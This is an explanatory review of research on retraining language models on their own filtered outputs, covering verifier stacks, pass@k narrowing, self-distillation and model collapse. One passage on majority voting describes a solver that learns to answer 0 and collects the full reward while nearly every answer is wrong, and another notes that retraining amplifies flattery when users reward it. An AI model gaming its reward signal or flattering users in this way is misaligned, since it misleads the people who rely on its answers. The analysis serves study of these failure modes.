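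With five repeats of each of the three kinds of question, a solution needs 15 favourable verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, a wrong solution with an 80 percent chance of passing each one would pass them all only 3.5 percent of the time, and a right solution with a 98 percent chance at each would pass 74 percent of the time. But the verdicts are not independent. If the model overlooks the same gap every time it reads a proof, further repeats won't catch it, so three different kinds of question may help more than 15 repeats of one.

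On two mathematics competitions, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 8.4 points after filtering with all three stages, but only 4.9 after filtering with a single prompt that asked whether the solution was correct. Both versions repeated their checks five times. These and the following scores come from tests with recorded answers or from running programs, so they don't depend on the model's own judgment of its answers.

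| Test of Qwen3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| HLE (expert academic questions) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics, which is the sum of the gains on the two competitions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so ten points correspond to three problems. An 8-billion-parameter model gained less than this one in mathematics and science and slightly more in programming. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse on HLE.

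Training Qwen3-4B on unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on both programming tests. Very strict filtering could also hurt when the model wrote few solutions per question, because too few were left to train on.

Zhang and colleagues at Apple report the opposite for programming. In their method, Simple Self-Distillation, the model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 competition problems, and developers fine-tune it on the solutions without testing them. They discard only empty answers and single-line stubs. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent, and five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. The share of hard problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1 to 54.1 percent, so greater consistency alone does not explain its improvement.

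The earlier calculation, in which training on all of a model's own answers changes nothing on average, does not apply here because it assumed that developers sample at the model's own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues change the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common, and cut off the least likely tokens at each step, keeping only the top ten in some runs. Training on the result pushes the probability of the discarded tokens towards zero. The model's own probabilities therefore act as a crude evaluation signal, applied to single tokens and not to whole solutions.

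Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure of programs. In some places, such as the middle of a formula, only one token works, and cutting off unlikely tokens removes errors. In others, such as the first line of a function, several approaches are possible, and a higher temperature keeps them available. Adjusting these settings at inference cannot give the same benefit, because one setting has to serve both kinds of place. Before self-training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct reached only 43.5 percent at its best temperature.

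The sampling settings may therefore explain much of the disagreement. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely. In runs that changed only the temperature, Zhang and colleagues got the best results when the training temperature multiplied by the test temperature was about 1.2. If Lee and Liang also tested at 0.8, their product was 0.64. The two teams also used different models and problems. Lee and Liang worked with reasoning models, while Zhang and colleagues saw their largest gains in models that answer without long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also explored settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may inflate their result on that benchmark, although their 30-billion-parameter model also gained 8.5 points on an earlier set of problems. No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time, and unfiltered training has so far been shown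 to succeed only on code.

### Turning writing into a game with a checkable answer

The spy game of Wang, Shi and colleagues has five players. For summaries and stories, the spy's copy is missing one continuous passage that makes up a fifth of the text. A writer's reward depends on how its votes compare with the other players' votes.

Suppose the spy gets three votes, one ordinary player gets two, and the other three get none. The ordinary players average 0.5 votes, 2.5 fewer than the spy. With the weights in the formula set to 1, the spy's reward is −2.5. The ordinary players split the opposite amount, 0.625 each, and each then gains or loses the difference between their average vote count and its own. The ordinary player with two votes ends with −0.875 and the other three with 1.125 each. The rewards sum to zero, so a writer gains only by looking better than the other players.

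This rewards good writing only if the players vote against the weaker texts. In 100 games on each task, Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the five outputs, and the ones that received more votes tended to rank lower. After training, Qwen3-4B's summaries of government reports also overlapped more with the reference summaries, and their ROUGE-L score rose from 30.2 to 36.7.

Ten doctoral students also judged the creative writing by ranking anonymous responses to 400 prompts. They ranked the trained Qwen3-4B above the original 80.0 percent of the time on prompts from WritingPrompts and 85.0 percent of the time on WritingBench. GPT-4o, the model judge, did so 81.3 and 75.1 percent of the time, respectively. The students thus confirmed the model judge's finding, at least for stories by one small model. Few of the other experiments on substitute signals include a human check.

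Training on the game also worked about as well as training on a rubric. GPT-4o preferred the spy-trained model's stories to those of a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric grades in 48.9 percent of comparisons on one benchmark and 48.2 percent on the other. The comparison probably favoured the rubric-trained model, since GPT-4o had also graded it during training. The spy-trained model won 59.3 and 56.2 percent of comparisons against a model trained with a weaker judge, Qwen3.5-27B.

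What the model learns depends on the task inside the game. Training on summaries also improved its stories, which GPT-4o preferred to the original model's in 59.1 percent of comparisons. Training on stories slightly improved its summaries. When the players had to write and solve mathematical problems, the model became worse at both, and its stories won 40.9 percent of comparisons.

A version for business advice could withhold a shop owner's rent from one of five advisers and have the others look for the reply that failed to take it into account. Training would then reward replies that use the facts she provides, which is part of good advice, but not correct forecasts of whether the second shop will make money, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't affect the result of the game.

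## What retraining on selected outputs changes in a model

Developers use test suites, rubrics or votes to select some of a model's outputs, then retrain the model on them. This can produce amplification, where the model more often finds solutions it could already reach, or compounding, where each round builds on earlier gains and extends what the model can reach. Yang and colleagues include something close to compounding in their definition of self-improvement, which requires each round to use earlier results to produce stronger training signals. Most of the measured gains so far look like amplification, although researchers disagree about whether longer or more varied training goes beyond it.

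### Selection as reweighting

Suppose a model solves a problem with one method 6 percent of the time, a second 3 percent and a third 1 percent, and fails the other 90 percent. If developers fine-tune it on the accepted answers until it matches their distribution exactly, the probabilities of the three methods rise to 60, 30 and 10 percent. Each method becomes ten times as likely, so their proportions stay the same. A method that started at zero probability would remain there. Another round on this problem would change nothing, because every answer already passes.

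Language models give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit comes from sampling. The 1 percent method has a 7.7 percent chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts. If it doesn't appear, the model trains only on the other methods, and the missing one tends to become rarer. For harder problems, the samples may contain no correct answer at all. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that eight attempts all fail 66 percent of the time when the model's success rate is 5 percent and 98 percent of the time when it is 0.2 percent. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

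Outputs that the model never samples can become more likely only indirectly. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so if training reinforces testing small cases on one problem, the model may start doing it on another where it never did before. Developers can also change the prompt during sampling, as STaR does with its hints, so that the model writes solutions it would not write unaided.

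### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-distillation

Fine-tuning on accepted answers only rescales their probabilities and ignores the failures. Reinforcement learning uses both. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, treat it as fine-tuning with weights, which are positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. They derive how much a training step changes the model's raw score for a token, which the model then converts into a probability. If training measures each attempt against the average, their result simplifies to

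average change in score = η·π·A

where η is the size of the training step, π is the token's current probability, and A is how much better than average the attempts containing it do. A token with a probability of 0.1 percent therefore moves 500 times more slowly than an equally good token at 50 percent. Failures help rare tokens only a little. When the model samples a bad token, training lowers its score and raises the scores of all the others, but again in proportion to their current probabilities.

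In theory, this should never make a model worse at a problem it can sometimes solve. With complete information about every possible answer, Zhou notes, reinforcement learning with a penalty on drifting from the original model would change a success rate p to

p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training favours correct answers. With β = 3, a success rate of 3 percent becomes 38 percent, and any rate between zero and 100 percent rises. Real training sees only a few attempts. If all eight fail, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, gets no training signal from the problem. Updates from other problems still change the shared parameters, and they can strengthen the model's usual wrong approach to this one. Zhou argues that rare correct solutions disappear in this way before training has sampled them often enough to protect them.

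In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an attempt, and the teacher, a copy of the model with a solution in its prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in that attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, without sorting attempts into right and wrong. It can therefore directly raise the probability of a token the student did not choose, if the teacher gives that token a high probability. The student gets a target at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually supplies one number for a whole attempt. But the teacher has the same knowledge as the student, apart from the solution in its prompt.

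### How a better model can solve fewer problems

To separate amplification from an increase in what the model can reach, researchers compare models over many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of problem. Before this training, the model solves type A 10 percent of the time and type B 3 percent. Training raises the rate for type A to 50 percent but lowers the rate for type B to 0.5 percent.

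| Model | Type A, per attempt | Type B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 3% | 6.5% | 39% | 93% |
| Trained | 50% | 0.5% | 25% | 52% | 64% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores almost four times as high as the base model, and it is still ahead with eight. From 13 attempts on, the base model is ahead. With 64 attempts, the base model solves nearly every type A problem, so training has no room to help on those, and training lowers the share of type B problems solved from 86 to 27 percent.

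Researchers do not know p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, so they typically sample a few hundred attempts per problem, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, would include at least one correct solution. For large k, the result is used to estimate which problems a model can solve. It is only an estimate, because even random text would eventually contain a correct solution given enough attempts.

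### Trained models compared with their base models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the course of one GRPO run, in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

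| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the 821 Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 almost tripled, while pass@256 fell by the equivalent of 43 problems. On the easier MATH500 set, pass@256 rose slightly before it fell. Most of the drop in pass@256 came late, when training was barely improving results on new problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and 3.2 points on the test problems.

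The size of the effect depends on the algorithm and the length of training. When Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on this model, three lowered its pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and the other three raised it by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had missed. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to school mathematics problems it rarely got right. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

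A loss of variety explains only part of the narrowing. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. A model of the same size did better than its base model at every number of attempts after training on text written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so model size did not set the limit either. Distillation added solutions that the smaller model did not produce by itself.

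### Evidence that training adds new solutions

Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 is biased against training. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of 256 failures in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on the problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still changes the shared parameters and can make other problems harder to solve. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

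Researchers tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, penalising each failed attempt. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 0.2 percent, it has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable from the start. The method that Yuan and colleagues built on this finding, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, mostly preserved the range of problems the base model could solve. Its pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 points above the base model's on three benchmarks and 10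 points, or three problems, higher on AIME 2025.

Zhou tried the opposite remedy, also on Qwen2.5-7B and Omni-MATH. On problems where the base model fails all eight attempts, Zhou's method drops the reward and only keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Over three runs, it scored 29.0 percent at pass@1 and 73.0 percent at pass@256, against 25.1 and 68.3 percent for ordinary GRPO. These figures need caution because Zhou's counts of lost problems are inconsistent, with 201 overall but 654 among the rarely solved problems alone. The first remedy trains only on unsolved problems and Zhou's drops the reward on them, so the two results together do not settle why ordinary training loses solutions.

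The evidence for new abilities is clearer in longer training. ProRL (2025) ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on varied tasks. According to Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, this training raised pass@k for every k, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had never solved in any number of attempts, including graph-colouring puzzles of sizes not seen in training. ProRL also penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and reset that copy during training.

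Yao and colleagues think that both sides are partly right, because training goes through two stages. Early on, a common and fairly good token gains probability fastest, while a better but rarer one hardly moves. As the common token approaches 100 percent, its growth slows, and most attempts now use it. Training compares each attempt with the average, so an attempt that uses the better token then scores above it. Researchers who stop training early would therefore see a narrowing, while those who continue could see an expansion. The derivation covers the choice of a single token, so it shows that such a recovery is possible but not how often it happens in real training. It also requires the model to keep sampling the better token occasionally.

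*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve in a different setting, navigating mazes with a model that takes both images and text. On mazes needing at least five steps and two turns, the base model failed even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10 percent of two-turn mazes. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for failure on a whole class of mazes than for failure on one problem, but the base model could rarely manage more than two steps, so it had a lot of room for improvement.

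Developers can also bring in solutions from outside the model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers used pass@k to find problems near or beyond the model's limit, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This is good evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but because the method used a teacher, it doesn't show that a model can do this alone.

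### A test with an exact checker and no teacher

Strozzi designed an experiment in which no stronger model could be responsible for the gains. The tasks use a small programming language for editing text such as names, dates and email addresses. The system creates each task by running a random program on random inputs. The model sees two input-output pairs and has to write a program that also works on hidden inputs. These tasks are easy to create but hard to solve, and checking a solution takes almost no computation.

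In each round, the model wrote programs to solve new tasks. An interpreter ran them, and the next version of the model trained on those that gave the right output on both the visible and the hidden inputs. The original program behind each task was never a training target. Strozzi started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained on tasks built from up to three components, and used it as the base model for the comparison. The experiment ran on a single graphics card.

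After two rounds, Strozzi tested the model on 200 easy tasks with up to three components and 200 hard tasks with up to four, more than in the training tasks.

| Test set | Base, pass@8 | Trained, pass@8 | Base, pass@64 | Trained, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

On the easy set, going from 8 to 64 attempts added 22 points for the base model and 8.5 for the trained one. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the base model scored higher on both sets at 64 attempts every time.

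The gains also shrank in the second round. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on the easy set rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, and on the hard set by 5.1 and then 2.8. In one of the four runs, the easy-set score fell in the second round. If the gains compounded, later rounds should add at least as much as earlier ones. But two rounds are too few to judge a trend, and in the run for which Strozzi lists the counts by type of task, the hard set gained four points in each round.

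Despite this narrowing, the training data became more varied over the same rounds, as the number of different correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. A developer who tracked only this variety would have concluded that the model was becoming more versatile.

Strozzi also found that some types of task looked impossible for the base model only because it had been tested on three to five examples of each. When tested on more examples, the model solved between 5 and 38 percent of them. Strozzi therefore doubts claims of new abilities, including ProRL's, that rest on problems the base model appeared never to solve, unless larger samples confirm that it solves none.

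The experiment covers one small model, one invented language and four training runs, which Strozzi considers too few for a reliable confidence interval. Strozzi also suggests that the exact checker may explain the lack of compounding, because it rewards only correct programs that the model already writes and nothing in the loop encourages the model to try unusual ones. Longer reinforcement learning with more exploration might therefore give different results.

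### The same answers as target, reward and context

A model's own answers can be far more useful in one role than in another. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave small Google models only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", with no human-written questions or answers.

1. The model writes a question on the topic, along with some reasoning and an answer.
2. It solves the question again without seeing that answer, and once more after rewording the question. The question stays only if both new answers match the original one.
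3. The student version of the model attempts the question several times. If every attempt gives the expected answer, the system discards the question as too easy.
4. The teacher sees the question with the generated reasoning and answer, while the student sees only the question. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's, which limits the effect of any one bad batch. Sick and colleagues compared this method with two others on the same generated data. Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the generated answer, and GRPO rewarded the model for agreeing with it. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 4 E2B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose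 the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Role of the generated answer | MMLU | GPQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.5% | 28.8% | 48.7% |
| Target | 38.3% | 30.8% | 50.8% |
| Reward | 37.3% | 30.3% | 50.3% |
| Teacher's context | 47.7% | 32.8% | 56.2% |

On MMLU, using the generated answer as a target changed the score by +0.8 points, using it as a reward by −0.2, and using it as context by +10.2. A good explanation is that a target limits the student to the text of the answer, while a teacher that is given the answer can combine it with everything else the model has learned. Using the answer as context also came close to a method that used human-curated questions and reference solutions, with an average gain of 7.3 points over the three tests, compared with 8.3.

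Much of the 10.2-point gain probably came from abilities the model already had. Before this training, Gemma 4 E2B scored 69.9 percent on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning first, while after the training it scored 47.7 percent without reasoning. Training the reasoning version added only 1.2 points on MMLU, about as much as fine-tuning did. But on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, it added 8.2 points, compared with 2.7 for fine-tuning and 2.3 for GRPO.

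Sick and colleagues also tested how much damage wrong answers do by turning off the filters in steps 2 and 3 and replacing a share of the generated answers with wrong ones. The table gives MMLU accuracy, which was 37.5 percent before training.

| Answers replaced with wrong ones | Answer as target | Answer as teacher's context |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
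| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

With three quarters of the answers replaced, fine-tuning left the model worse than before training, while self-distillation still improved it by 3.3 points. Training with no answer or reasoning in the teacher's prompt gave almost the same score, 40.6 percent, so the averaged teacher alone seems to account for this gain. The teacher apparently ignored most of the wrong answers, so they did little harm but did not help.

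The filters in step 2 check whether the model agrees with itself, so consistent errors still get into the training data. Sick and colleagues state that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge". They tested only small models on hand-picked topics, and some training mixtures hurt other skills. Training on a mixture of topics from MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems by 4.9 points.

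### The value of amplification

Retraining can make a model more useful even if it only raises the success rate on problems the model could already solve occasionally. If a model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts, a user has a 0.8 percent chance of seeing it in eight attempts and needs about 690 for an even chance. If training raises the success rate to 50 percent, most users get the solution in one or two attempts.

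Small gains in reliability also matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps and an error in any of them ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. A model could gain this reliability without learning to do any new step.

Amplification also gives later training more successes to learn from. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.1 percent, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of containing at least one success. At a success rate of 5 percent, the chance is 56 percent. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones to that level, reinforcement learning can begin to reward correct solutions that almost never appeared before.

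Losing rare solutions matters most when a checker can test many attempts. A developer with a complete test suite and cheap computation may prefer a base model that solves 68 percent of tasks in 64 attempts to a trained one that solves 61.5 percent. Without such a checker, someone has to choose among the attempts. In Strozzi's experiment, the base model's eight attempts included a correct program for 47 percent of the easy tasks, but even after programs that failed two visible examples were removed, picking one without further guidance solved only 34 percent. A second model, which Strozzi trained to predict which programs would pass the hidden inputs, raised this to about 43 percent.

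When a shop owner asks a model whether to expand, no program can pick the best of 64 replies, so she depends on the quality of a typical reply. Retraining can improve the typical reply without teaching the model anything new about business. But if owners also reward flattery, retraining makes both flattery and good advice more common.

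## What happens when the loop is repeated

In Strozzi's experiment, the second round of training added less than the first. The effect of later rounds depends on whether developers keep earlier data, where new tasks come from, and whether the evaluation signal stays accurate as the model changes. When these conditions are bad, further rounds leave a model worse than it was at the start.

### Model collapse from unfiltered output

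Researchers have studied repetition most thoroughly in a process simpler than the loop, with no evaluation step, in which a model generates data, the next model trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that quality declines over the generations. They were mainly concerned with the internet, where future models will train on their predecessors' text if developers collect web pages indiscriminately.

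"The Curse of Recursion" divides the decline into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is sampling. If a model gives a phrase a probability of one in a million and generates 500,000 phrases for its successor, there is a 61 percent chance that the phrase never appears, in which case the successor has no evidence that it exists. Errors also arise when a model is too limited to represent its data or when training does not find the best fit.

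Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on a collection of real text lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 34 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Each model then read every 64-token passage of the original text and wrote the next 64 tokens, and the next model was trained on these continuations. Without any original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10 percent of the original data was included in every round, performance worsened only slightly, although these runs also trained for twice as many passes over the data. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

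The generation method probably sped up the decline. The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so rare wording was already scarce in the first generated dataset. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that earlier studies of models trained repeatedly on their own text conflict, with some reporting gains.

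### Refitting a normal distribution to its own samples

The simplest case of collapse has an exact solution. In this case, we draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ² and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. We then draw n numbers from the fitted distribution and repeat the process.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. After k rounds,

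expected variance = σ²·((n − 1)/n)^k

With n = 100, each round keeps 99 percent of the expected variance, so about 37 percent remains after 100 rounds, 13 percent after 200 and 5 percent after 300. With n = 10,000, 99 percent remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 corrects the estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero, even though its expected value stays at σ² in every round. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors is usually small. For example, a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original. With n = 100, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds. The average across runs doesn't show this collapse because a few runs, in which the variance has grown several times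 over, keep it at 100 percent.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, plotted 25 such runs with n = 100, and the spread tended to zero in all of them. They calculated that this takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to n, which they consider slow because real training sets are large. Similarly, they found that a word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurs 1,000 times therefore has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. For a word that occurs three times, the lower bound is 26 percent after only ten rounds. If language models behaved like these simple distributions, a few rounds on large samples would barely affect common knowledge but could remove rare knowledge.

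### Keeping earlier data and checking new data

These calculations assume that each round's output replaces all earlier data, that the sample size stays the same, and that nothing filters the output. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, changed the sample size. They considered the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, estimated from n real numbers in the first round and from n₁, n₂ and so on generated numbers in later ones. After T rounds, the expected squared error is

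1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_(T−1)

Each round adds sampling error, and nothing corrects the estimate. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first round's error. The last row covers a growing pool, where developers add n generated numbers per round and refit to everything collected so far.

| What each round trains on | Error after 100 rounds | Error after endless rounds |
|---|---|---|
| n new numbers only | 100 | no limit |
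| New numbers only, n × the round number | 5.2 | no limit |
| New numbers only, doubling every round | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All real and generated numbers so far | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Xu and colleagues prove that if earlier data is discarded, the sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to prevent collapse, and faster still if the fitting method is biased. Doubling the sample each round is fast enough but impractical, since the thirtieth round would need more than 500 million times the original sample. Accumulating data works better and needs far less of it, because each new batch is a shrinking share of the pool and changes the estimate less and less. They cite earlier work that found the same benefit in linear regression and in a wider family of statistical models, and that prevented collapse by regularly adding new real data.

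Keeping data limits the damage, but the model can still improve only by luck. If the second round uses as many generated numbers as the first used real ones, its estimate is closer to the truth 35 percent of the time. A larger generated sample raises this towards 50 percent, but never above it. If an outside evaluation signal showed which of the two estimates was closer, and developers kept only that one, the error would never rise and would fall in about a third of second rounds.

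### Zenil's argument that self-training degenerates

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, extends the mathematics of collapse into an argument against AI systems that improve themselves without limit. In its strongest form, the argument starts from what imitation can achieve. When a successor model R trains on samples from a model Q, its expected loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable Q's output is, and R cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when R equals Q. A perfect student is therefore identical to its teacher. This agrees with the earlier calculation that training on all of a model's answers changes nothing on average.

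Real training uses a finite sample, which reduces variety. Let V be the chance that two random outputs differ. If each successor exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from its predecessor, V is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. By the data-processing inequality, a successor that depends on the world only through its predecessor cannot contain more information about the world than the predecessor did, so information lost in one round cannot return in a later one.

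The first version of the paper claimed that degeneration becomes inevitable as the share of real data in each round approaches zero, and that reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers collapses in a similar way. A later revision rejects the first claim. If the share of real data is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the gap between the model and reality after 99 rounds is 1 percent of what it was at the start. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes. In this calculation, a share that falls towards zero can still be enough if the total influence of real data is large enough. With finite samples, the number of real examples per round must also keep growing.

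The argument does not cover loops with an outside checker. The data-processing inequality applies when the successor learns about the world only through its predecessor, and a test result gives it another source. Zenil accepts this in the revision, treating game rules, proof checkers and measured running times as independent constraints. With such constraints, the loop can stay open even if the model writes almost all the training text.

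A possible objection to this is that an interpreter only works out what a program's text already determines, so in the strict mathematical sense its output adds no information. Zenil's reply is that a learner with limited computation cannot use everything its data determines. Suppose a list of 1,024 positions contains a single 1 and the rest are 0. The full list determines where the 1 is, which is 10 bits of information, but a learner that can inspect only half the list gains 5.5 bits on average. Running a program is like inspecting more of the list. The same reasoning weakens the argument as it applies to loops without a checker, because a model may also contain knowledge that it cannot use reliably until training makes that knowledge accessible. This would explain how Sick and colleagues obtained gains from topic names alone.

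Repeated training also reduces variety among correct answers, even when a checker removes the wrong ones. In the earlier example, a model's correct solutions used three methods in proportions of 60, 30 and 10 percent, so two random solutions use different methods 54 percent of the time. If developers keep ten correct solutions per round and the model learns exactly the proportions among those ten, this figure falls to 19 percent on average after ten rounds. The checker does not prevent this loss because it accepts all three methods.

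A chess program can always be checked against the same rules, but a system that is supposed to get better at everything, including new kinds of problem, would also need better ways of judging its work. Zenil argues that the more of its own evaluation a system does, the less there is to stop it from optimising a mistaken standard. For business advice, this problem arises in the first round, because developers have no exact checker to start with.

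### Majority votes that grow less accurate

Majority voting is an example of a signal that the model supplies for itself. R-Zero's proposer sets questions near the limit of the solver's ability, and the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper by Liu and colleagues, reports that the model's overall performance peaked early and then declined. It reports the same pattern for Dr. Zero, a related system for training search agents.

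Harder questions can weaken such a signal. The table extends the earlier example of nine attempts per question, in which all wrong attempts give the same answer, the worst case for voting.

| Single attempts that are right | Voted labels that are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% |

When the proposer gets a larger reward for harder questions, the loop moves down this table. Between the first and third rows, the solver's accuracy falls by 20 points and label accuracy falls by 25. The solver then trains on more wrong labels, so its common mistakes become more common and the next set of labels gets worse. If its mistakes were scattered over many answers, the labels would stay much more accurate.

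Voting can also fail suddenly. Suppose the solver sometimes skips the reasoning and answers 0. On questions where its reasoned attempts are right 70 percent of the time and its other mistakes are scattered, the right answer remains the most common until the solver takes this shortcut in 41 percent of attempts. Training discourages the shortcut below that threshold, but above it 0 becomes the label and training penalizes right answers. On questions where reasoned attempts are right only 10 percent of the time, the threshold is 9 percent. Because the same parameters handle both kinds of question, training on the hard ones can make the shortcut more frequent on the easier ones too, until it passes their threshold as well. The solver then ends up answering 0 on every attempt and earning the full reward, although almost every answer is wrong.

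This would explain the collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe in longer training on rewards for agreement. An exact checker cannot fail this way, because whether it marks an answer correct does not depend on how often the model gives that answer. Liu and colleagues note that some systems periodically use data with known answers to correct the part of the model that evaluates.

### When more data contains nothing more to learn

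Accurate labels do not guarantee progress either, because new tasks may contain nothing the model can still learn. Liu and colleagues describe a self-improving system as one model that acts as proposer, solver and verifier, with the verifier providing the training signal. They argue that the system can keep improving only if each round's data contains more learnable information than the previous round's.

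To define this, they imagine a learner that describes a dataset as briefly as possible. It first states a model of the data, then lists whatever the model fails to predict:

total length = length of the model + length of the unpredicted remainder

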